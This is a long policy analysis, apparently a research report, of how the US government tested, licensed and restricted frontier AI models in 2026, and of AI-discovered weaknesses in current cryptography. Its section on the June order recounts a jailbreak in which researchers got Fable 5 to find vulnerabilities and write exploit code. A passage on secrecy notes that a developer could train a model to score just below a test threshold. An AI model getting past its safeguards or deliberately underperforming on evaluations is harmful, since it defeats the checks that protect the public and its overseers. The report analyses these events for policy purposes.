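Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, wrote: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The label has no legal effect under section 3, but every other official would learn from it that the NSA considers the model a powerful hacking tool. A developer that had refused to cooperate would be in a weak position if the Commerce Department then considered export controls.

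Adam Conner, who wrote both the Center for American Progress analysis and the later article on open questions, argues that the system is already de facto licensing. He concedes that no single step amounts to a licence, but the government restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June, and two weeks later OpenAI limited its own launch at the government's request and widened it only after officials agreed. He thinks OpenAI had Anthropic's treatment in mind.

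He is probably right about that, although OpenAI has not said so. A company might also agree to a short delay because it wants government contracts or because it thinks the request is reasonable. No developer is publicly known to have released a covered model against the government's wishes. If one did and nothing happened to it, the programme would deserve to be called voluntary.

"Licensing in practice" fairly describes how the government handled the most advanced closed models in June and July. The evidence since August is much thinner and rests largely on VandeHei's report. The phrase does not fit open-weight models at all. In one respect the arrangement is harder on developers than a real licence, because a licensing law would normally specify the standard they had to meet, how long a decision would take and where they could appeal.

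For that reason some critics want more formal regulation. War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, argues that the country needs the kind of body the order was written to avoid. It warns that unpredictable interruptions will drive customers to Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. Conner wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, provided the government discloses the restriction and courts can review it. He sees two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at this.

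Congress would have to overcome the objection that defeated the 90-day draft, which was that a licensing office with too few experts could hold up every release, including harmless ones. A law would address most of that concern if it covered only models above a published threshold and treated a release as approved when the office had not responded within 30 days.

### Why the tests are secret, and who checks the testers

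Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, gives the main reason for secrecy before criticising it. If the benchmark were public, an adversary could work out which attacks the American government can and cannot detect. Publication could also let a foreign developer train its models on the tasks, or let an American developer that wanted to avoid the label train its model to score just below the threshold. Some tasks may also be based on real flaws that nobody has repaired.

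Those are good reasons to hide the tasks, but weaker reasons to hide what the government is trying to measure. AISI has published the length and difficulty of "The Last Ones", which isn't enough information for anyone to pass the test. The NSA could describe its threshold in similar terms.

Hickok objects that almost nobody can check the NSA's decisions. The order does not require an unclassified report to Congress or give any role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. She also sees no way to get the criteria or results through a freedom of information request. Even a developer's own engineers may not see the results if they lack security clearances. Drug approval has checks that this process lacks, since regulators work from published criteria and courts can review their records. The comparison is limited, though, because publishing the NSA's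 criteria could help attackers, a risk that drug standards don't carry.

A developer might need to appeal because chance can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the threshold were success in at least half of the attempts at a simulated attack, and the NSA gave each model ten attempts. A model that succeeds 40% of the time on average would still reach the threshold in about 37% of such tests, and one that succeeds 60% of the time would miss it in about 17%. These numbers are invented, but AISI also gave models ten attempts at its networks. A developer that knows only the verdict cannot tell whether it was due to bad luck, but one that also knew the number of attempts could ask for more.

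Secrecy could also hide favouritism. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party but not the other early access to a new model, or holding back a competitor of a company in which the president's family has invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened, but under the present rules outsiders would have no way to find out.

The NSA also has its own interest in the models it tests. According to Defense One, officials told the New York Times that the agency was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could identify weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Thirty days with a stronger model would give the NSA time to search widely used software before the software's makers could.

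As a possible safeguard, the order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality and use, among other things. The framework could therefore limit the NSA to testing, or require it to report every flaw the tests uncover to the software's maker. The framework's text is secret, so outsiders do not know whether it does either. If it does neither, the VEP should still apply to any zero-day the agency finds, but the VEP allows agencies to keep flaws secret.

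Developers also take a risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that officials may ask participating companies probing questions about a model's design and training data, and that government systems holding those details could attract hackers.

Closer oversight could follow the British model, in which the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office inspects GCHQ and publishes its conclusions without revealing any flaws. An American inspector with the right clearances could do the same for the NSA's tests. Even without an inspector, the government could publish how many models it had tested, how many it had designated and how long it had delayed them, because these figures would not help an adversary pass a test or hide an attack.

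### Testing by allied governments

Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Developers were doing so just before the framework was finished. AISI needed the companies' help to run its July test with their cyber filters off.

The order neither permits nor forbids this. An allied laboratory might count as one of the "other trusted partners". If so, the American government would help decide whether AISI received a covered model, and AISI could receive it up to 30 days after the NSA. Export controls could stop the transfer regardless of the framework.

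There is a security argument for having few laboratories test a model before release, because each additional one is another place from which it could leak. AISI was slow to notice the attacks during its July test, which adds to this concern.

The argument for sharing is stronger. British hospitals and banks face the same attacks as American ones, and Hickok doubts that many foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them. A second laboratory may also find problems the first one missed. AISI publishes many of its results, which is more valuable now that CAISI reportedly cannot. If the US government will not let developers send a model to AISI before release, it could at least give AISI the NSA's results, since the two countries already share far more sensitive intelligence through the Five Eyes.

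## Government limits on who may use a model

The White House was trying to limit the use of Mythos Preview more than a month before President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. In late April 2026, it told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to about 120. This account comes from The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which draws on Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg reports whose source was an unnamed administration official.

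The administration gave two reasons. One was the risk of misuse, which worried officials more after the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview. The other was that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own work with the model. If capacity were fixed and each organisation used the same amount, each one's share would fall from 2% to about 0.8%. But Anthropic could have reserved capacity for agencies by contract, so a shortage was a better reason to limit new users' usage than to exclude them.

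In early June Anthropic went ahead with a larger expansion of Project Glasswing, and it is unclear whether the White House had dropped its objection. One of the new members was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. Within days the White House ordered the company's access revoked over alleged ties to China, according to a Wired report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*.

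### The June order

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the United States, and it threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

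The order followed a report of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, had gotten Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials.

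The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* quotes him as saying the government then acted "reluctantly". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it.

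Anthropic later tested other models on the same examples. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. These are the company's tests of its own product, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat them.

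The reported examples were harmless, but they don't rule out the government's fear that the technique could have unlocked something worse. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a wide range, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It accepted that somebody probably would one day.

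### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners". South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that, according to a source who spoke to Reuters, the list included more than 100 companies and institutions, many of them Fortune 500 firms. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. That order makes sense if officials trusted vetted users more than filters.

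Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, his letter said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for these and future models. He kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

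Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed. The company promised designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research. It also promised to take part in the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. To deal with the jailbreak, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, including some from people repairing their own software.

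### The limits on OpenAI

While Fable 5 was still off, two White House offices, one responsible for cyber policy and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (25 June 2026). This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its release.

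About 20 companies got GPT-5.6 the next day. OpenAI said it had "shared" their participation with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had expected it might have to stagger the launch, but had not expected officials to approve each customer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI nonetheless described the arrangement as voluntary.

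Officials lifted the limits after CAISI tested the model. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a source said OpenAI sent technical experts to help and kept them in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI scheduled the general launch for 9 July, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

The government continued to approve customers after that launch. In mid-July CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which companies could join Project Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, recounts that the White House called participation voluntary but CNBC's two sources disagreed. VandeHei's December report of rejected models suggests that the interventions continued.

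Foreign partners are less certain of keeping access than American ones. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was keeping allies from the most powerful models, while Anthropic and officials continued to work on the planned expansion of Glasswing abroad. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile". A British bank that builds its defences around Mythos has to plan for losing it overnight, which is a reason to keep a second tool, even a worse one.

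### How export law works

U.S. export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Otherwise, a foreign engineer could evade the law by reading the plans for a controlled machine in an American office and carrying the knowledge home. For example, a company in Boston that shows controlled chip designs to a Canadian on a work visa has exported them to Canada. Permanent residents count as Americans for this purpose.

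The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on one company without changing the rules for others. It sends an "is informed" letter telling the company that it now needs permission for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that the department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and that broader public restrictions often follow.

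Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited two powers. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The other allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will get the item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that public information about the models provided a factual basis for that concern, but finds no precedent for applying this power to every foreigner in the world.

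### Whether using a model is an export

The answer depends on what the company is said to have exported. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three possibilities: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

Model weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only the employees who handle them. Some of those employees are foreigners, and Anthropic might have needed them to fix the jailbreak.

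The law might also cover some of a model's answers. It defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A working exploit might meet that definition, but most of what people ask a chatbot for clearly would not. A control on dangerous answers would still let a French user ask Fable 5 for a recipe, but Lutnick's order covered recipes too.

The order's legal support is weakest on access, which is what it actually restricted. A user sends a question and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had also treated the remote use of software as outside export controls. The House of Representatives passed a bill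 in January 2026 to extend those controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

Commerce's best reply is that a rival with access could gradually copy the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The comparison is convincing for someone who asks Fable 5 a few dozen questions, but less so for a company that sends millions to copy the model. A limit on bulk use would deal with that company without shutting out everyone else.

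Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5 and sued on 23 June to have the order thrown out. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which made a court ruling much less likely. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control for models above stated technical thresholds, using an existing holding category for newly controlled items. Developers would then know in advance which models were affected, though the department would still need to argue convincingly that access is an export.

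### Free speech and due process

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects that the order restricted speech. In the 1990s it fought export controls on encryption software, in cases that helped establish that the First Amendment protects computer code. It argues that language models likewise carry ideas and technical knowledge, and that officials can easily abuse export controls imposed without clear standards.

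The encryption cases are an imperfect guide because they concerned people who wanted to publish their code, whereas Anthropic keeps its code and weights secret. The objection is stronger when applied to a model's answers. If Commerce defends its order by saying that those answers are controlled information, it comes close to admitting that it is licensing what people may read. Legion also argued in its complaint that the answers are "informational materials", which sanctions law protects. The 2018 export control act has no such protection, so this argument would help Legion only if the government relied on its sanctions powers.

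The due process objection is about how the government reached its decision. Anthropic says the letter did not explain the danger in any detail, and the company had to work out for itself which report had caused the alarm. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

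Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had conducted the interagency review and given the public notice that the 2018 act requires. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

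The government's best defence is the need for speed. Public notice takes months, and describing a working jailbreak in public would also help attackers use it. Commerce could still have given Anthropic the evidence in confidence on the day it acted, and set a date on which the order would lapse unless renewed. Those two changes would make an emergency letter much easier to defend.

### Five explanations for the limits

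The stated reasons may be incomplete. The table lists five possible motives, each with the fact that best supports it and the fact that is hardest to reconcile with it.

| Motive | What it predicts | Best evidence for it | Hardest fact to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of misuse | Limits begin when safeguards fail and end when the developer repairs them | Commerce withdrew the June order after Anthropic blocked the jailbreak | GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws and stayed on sale |
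| Protection from foreign spies | Limits fall on foreigners and on companies tied to rival states | The White House had SK Telecom cut off over alleged ties to China | The June order also covered citizens of close allies |
| Priority for government computing | Officials cap other users while agencies keep working | The administration gave this reason in April | Parts of the NSA lost access in June |
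| Pressure on a disfavoured company | Anthropic fares worse than rivals with similar models | Anthropic got an order with penalties, and OpenAI got a request | Officials limited GPT-5.6 only two weeks later |
| Keeping known flaws usable | Officials keep models away from the companies that repair software | Fewer searchers would make rediscovery slower | Officials created Gold Eagle to coordinate repairs |

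Sacks has made the fullest case that fear of misuse motivated the order. He described the jailbreak as giving Fable 5 the "operability of a cyber weapon". GPT-5.5 could do the same things, but this weakens the explanation less than it seems to, because a complete jailbreak of Fable 5 would yield something close to Mythos 5, while a complete jailbreak of GPT-5.5 yields only GPT-5.5. Fear of misuse is a poorer explanation for the order's focus on nationality, since American criminals can misuse a model too. The order probably focused on nationality because the government's available tool was export law, which deals with foreigners.

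In his letter, Lutnick argued for the second motive, protection from spies. That motive gives a reason to cover allied countries, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in Germany. But the officer could also use a stolen American account, and an order based on nationality would not have stopped that if Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality. Axios offers another interpretation of the treatment of allies, that the administration uses models, like chips, to gain influence. The administration could have had either motive or both, and the public record does not show which.

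The wish to reserve computing power explains part of the April dispute but little else. Only an unnamed official is known to have argued for it, and Lutnick gave different reasons in his letters. By June Anthropic was selling Fable 5 to the general public, which suggests it had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations.

Several outsiders have argued that the June order was a punishment. Brown (2026) wrote in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* that the order "sure looks like payback" for the company's refusal to drop its limits on military use. EFF made a similar charge, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, said the government had singled Anthropic out as a public example. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. A federal court ruled for Anthropic on its First Amendment claim in the Pentagon case (*Anthropic v.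 DOW Summary Judgment Order*, 2026), which makes further retaliation easier to believe.

Hostility toward Anthropic probably explains the harshness of the order and the lack of warning better than it explains the decision to act. Amazon raised the alarm, and it had invested in Anthropic and had no obvious wish to hurt it. The government may also have treated Anthropic differently from OpenAI because OpenAI agreed to limit its model, while Anthropic, according to Sacks, refused to withdraw its own.

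No public document shows that any agency supported these limits to keep known flaws usable. The American Civil Liberties Union, a rights group, has argued that governments have "a strong incentive" to keep exploits secret, but it was not writing about AI models. The Next Web suggested in April that the government wanted to monopolise Mythos for its own use. It based this on the NSA's access and the White House's objection, both of which also fit the stated reasons.

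TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* provides the closest thing to evidence. It relays a report that officials wanted GPT-5.6 delayed so that intelligence agencies could identify threats before hostile governments got the model. Wanting early access is consistent with defence as well as spying.

A lack of documents proves little, because a document about secret flaws would itself be secret. Officials' actions are better evidence, and most of them suggest that the limits were not meant to protect a stockpile of such flaws. The organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June run and defend critical infrastructure, so they had strong reasons to report the flaws they found. An agency trying to protect its stockpile would have wanted to use the model itself while keeping it from companies like Microsoft and Apple,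 and nobody has reported an official asking for that.

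## AI discoveries in cryptography and the request to pause work

Restricting access to a model does not stop its developer's own staff from making dangerous discoveries with it. In the autumn of 2026, the NSA reportedly asked AI companies to pause part of their research because their models were finding weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and software updates secure. The agency both breaks codes and protects US systems that rely on them, so it had reason to fear such weaknesses and to want them for itself.

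### Why a weak encryption method is worse than a software flaw

The FreeBSD flaw was a mistake in one program, and its developers repaired it in a week. A weakness in an encryption method affects every product that uses the method, even if its programmers made no mistakes.

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web browsing, messaging apps and Bitcoin. A computer chooses a secret number k, multiplies a fixed point G on a curve by it, and publishes kG. Computing kG is quick, but recovering k from it should take impossibly long. On P-256, a widely used curve with 256-bit numbers, the best published attack needs about 2^128 steps. A machine that did a billion billion steps per second would take about 11 trillion years.

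Cryptographers call a method broken if anyone finds a substantially faster attack, even an impractical one. An attack on P-256 that needed 2^100 steps would count, although a machine that could finish a 2^80-step attack in two weeks would need about 40,000 years for this one. People who hear that a method is broken therefore learn little about the danger unless they also know how many steps the attack needs.

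Replacing a cryptographic method is slow because both ends of a connection must support the new one. NSA (2026) also warned that the methods a device uses to check its built-in software may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so the owner may have to replace the hardware. Governments were already planning to move to post-quantum cryptography because a large quantum computer could break today's common methods. Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022) shows that the NSA expected the change to take 13 years on its most sensitive networks.

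An eavesdropper can also record encrypted traffic now and read it later. American agencies gave this warning about quantum computers in NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023). The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Some secrets will come out too soon if x + y > z, where x is the number of years a message must stay secret, y is the number of years until its sender has switched to a safe method, and z is the number of years until an adversary can break the old one. For example, a foreign ministry that needs 15 years of secrecy and takes four years to switch risks having secrets exposed too soon if anyone breaks its old method within 19 years.

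According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), an order that President Trump signed in June 2026 requires American agencies' most important systems to change how they agree on secret keys by 2030 and how they sign data by 2031. Everything else has until 2035. Signatures can wait slightly longer because an attacker who learns to forge one in 2031 gains nothing from traffic recorded in 2026.

This makes early knowledge unusually valuable to a spy agency. Access through a weak encryption method fades slowly even after everyone knows about the weakness, whereas in the simple model of a secret flaw, access ends when someone reports the flaw and the maker repairs it. If half of the remaining systems switched to another method every three years, the agency would still get the equivalent of about 4.3 years of full access after the announcement. The best targets would probably switch sooner, but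 even after the switch the agency could read whatever it had already recorded from them. An adversary who found the weakness would have the same advantages, so the harm at home, D in the model, also rises.

### Private warnings and a request to pause

Cryptographers were already uneasy in October, after OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that some feared AI would find new ways to break encryption. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer that they were progressing faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

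The administration then asked the companies to pause the work, according to VandeHei, who could not establish whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the results. A thief would not need the model weights, since a few pages describing an attack might be enough.

The New York Times gave a fuller account of the request, which Faisal (2026) summarises in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. According to people familiar with the matter, the NSA asked the two companies to stop their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. The NSA has not confirmed this. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that when the agency described its work with AI companies on 8 December, it did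 not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow their research.

The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported on 30 November that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. He said that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to a longer extract in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026). His warning covered discrete logarithms, the type of problem that protects elliptic-curve cryptography, and factoring large numbers, which protects the older RSA method. The published extracts do not mention the NSA, though Chen may have been responding to the agency.

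### The lattice papers

Anthropic published cryptographic research on the same day, 30 November, and many people confused it with the secret findings. The papers concern lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards, and describe an attack that would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Anthropic showed the work to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing it. The company said the work had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in lattices of that kind.

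The secret findings are about methods already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI later said the two matters were unrelated. Anyone can check the lattice papers, but only a small group has seen the secret findings.

The NSA reportedly asked for the pause weeks before 30 November, the date of the papers, yet Anthropic still published them. Either the request did not cover finished work on future standards, or the company did not pause everything it was asked to.

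### The warnings of December

On 2 December the NSA told the owners of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, and that these, together with quantum computers, were a "significant threat". The same day, the NSA said in a joint statement with CISA and the National Cyber Director's office that the advances were not "an immediate and widespread threat". Both descriptions could be true if an attack exists but takes a lot of resources, or if it still needs work, but the agencies did not tell the public which was the case.

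Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the call to switch. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him advising people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they too advised businesses to move quickly.

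In *Cryptographic agility* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also advised organisations to prepare to change cryptographic methods quickly, because cryptography was developing faster than they were used to. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use. Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer. He said questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

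On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and they plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the companies and the administration coordinated their statements that day, after a week of conflicting warnings that had unsettled markets.

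### Which methods are probably affected

No official has named the weak methods. The best public guess comes from Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptographic code of the Go programming language. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) noted that the NSA told its readers to look for P-256 and other curves of about the same size, but still accepts RSA and the larger curve P-384 as stopgaps. He concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Because the NSA mentioned no breakthrough in quantum hardware, he also concluded that the attack runs on ordinary computers.

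Schneier wrote on 3 December that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, as cryptographers use the word. int08h notes that Google Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. But the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi pointed out that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved list about ten years earlier, so leaving it out again is weak evidence of a new attack. Matishak and Martin add that the guidance does not call any of the methods broken. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a common form of RSA. This fits Valsorda's reading better than Prince's broader advice.

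Valsorda's inference is probably right, since several signs support it. But it does not establish how much an attack would cost, which matters most to anyone deciding how quickly to act.

### The NSA's record in cryptography

The NSA has often learned of cryptographic discoveries before the public did, and it has used that lead both to strengthen and to weaken encryption.

In the mid-1970s the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), chose an IBM design as the Data Encryption Standard and asked the NSA to examine it. The NSA already knew of differential cryptanalysis, an attack that compares how a cipher treats pairs of slightly different messages. IBM had discovered the attack too. According to the NSA's declassified history, the agency helped strengthen the S-boxes, the tables that scramble the data, against such attacks, though IBM's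 designers said the work was theirs. The NSA also pressed for a 48-bit key when IBM wanted 64 bits, and they settled on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key is 256 times faster than trying every 64-bit key.

Don Coppersmith of IBM disclosed in 1994 that the company had kept the attack secret after talking to the NSA, because it would have worked against many other ciphers. The secret had lasted about 16 years, until two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, found the attack independently and published it around 1990. The cipher's short key was a publicly known weakness from the start, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. When the cipher was designed, the NSA protected users against the secret attack but left them exposed to any organisation rich enough to build a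 machine to search for the key, and few organisations at the time were as rich as the NSA.

Around 1980 the NSA tried to see academic discoveries before they were published. Its director, Bobby Inman, argued that open research on codes could harm national security, and according to int08h, the agency sought a standing committee to review papers. In 1981 a study group of academic and professional bodies recommended a voluntary version, in which authors would send their drafts to the NSA but could ignore its objections. This gave the agency early knowledge of some results but little power to keep them secret. In 1989 it objected to Ralph Merkle's paper on new ciphers, and his employer, Xerox, agreed not to publish it. Someone passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

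The reported request to AI companies is also voluntary, but it is more likely to work for a while, because a few companies that guard their research are easier to persuade than hundreds of academics whose careers depend on publishing.

Under a 1951 law, defence agencies see sensitive patent applications early and can have the patent office forbid inventors to disclose them. In 1978, at the NSA's request, the office sent such orders to George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist who had designed an encryption device, and to a Seattle group that had invented a voice scrambler. The inventors protested publicly, and the government lifted both orders within months. Secrecy lasted much longer for inventors inside the government. William Friedman, an army codebreaker who later worked for the NSA, applied for a patent on a cipher system in 1933, and the office granted it in 2000, three decades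 after his death. Secrecy orders would probably not cover the 2026 findings, because nobody can patent pure mathematics and an AI company does not need to apply for a patent.

The last case, Dual_EC, did the most damage to the NSA's reputation. The NSA wrote Dual_EC, a method of generating the random numbers from which computers make keys, and NIST made it a standard in 2006. It uses two fixed points on a curve, P and Q. At each step, the generator multiplies Q by a secret number s to produce its output, and P by s to get the next secret number. If whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ, they can multiply the output point sQ by d to get dsQ, which equals sP. That gives them the next secret number, so they can predict everything that follows. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can recover them by trying at most 65,536 possibilities.

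Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this danger in 2007. NIST advised against using the standard only after newspapers reported in 2013, from Snowden's documents, that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. NIST later withdrew it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products, though RSA denied knowingly building in a back door. The NSA has never publicly confirmed that it knew d.

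If the NSA knew d, this was a clear example of a "nobody but us" weakness, since only someone who knew d could use it. The NSA still lost exclusive control of it. In 2012 unknown hackers broke into the code of Juniper, a network equipment maker that used Dual_EC, and replaced Q with a point of their own. This let them decrypt traffic that Juniper's customers thought was private, and the company did not disclose the change until December 2015.

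### Whether the NSA acted as a defender

In December 2026 the NSA steered users away from methods that somebody can apparently weaken, whereas with Dual_EC it had steered them towards a method that it could probably break. It also issued the warning sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei, and shared the discovery with Britain. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that many cryptographers regard the NSA as a malicious actor, but found it the most useful source of technical information that week. NIST's only statement named no algorithms and did not seem to address the secret findings.

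Nobody outside the NSA can rule out that it recommends the new standards because it can break those too, but there is now less reason to suspect this. Anthropic's model searched for attacks on lattices and found nothing practical. The NSA has also relaxed its objection to hybrids, which combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker must break both. Valsorda reports that it now accepts a widely available hybrid because speed matters more. An agency with a secret attack on the new method would probably keep objecting to hybrids, although a hybrid gives less protection if its older half is one of the weakened curves.

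The warning is good evidence that the NSA wanted American systems repaired, but it does not show that the agency gave up much. Two companies had separately found the weaknesses within months, and they pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Even an agency interested only in spying could not have counted on keeping the secret for long. The NSA can also keep reading the traffic it has already stored, as well as foreign traffic from anyone who is slow to switch. It warned defenders but withheld the method, so other attackers have to find the attack themselves.

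The request to pause is harder to judge. China could steal a working attack and use it against systems that will take years to replace, so delay helps defenders. Confining the research to a small group also reduces the number of people who could leak it. But this would also let the NSA see every new attack first, and no published rule prevents it from using one.

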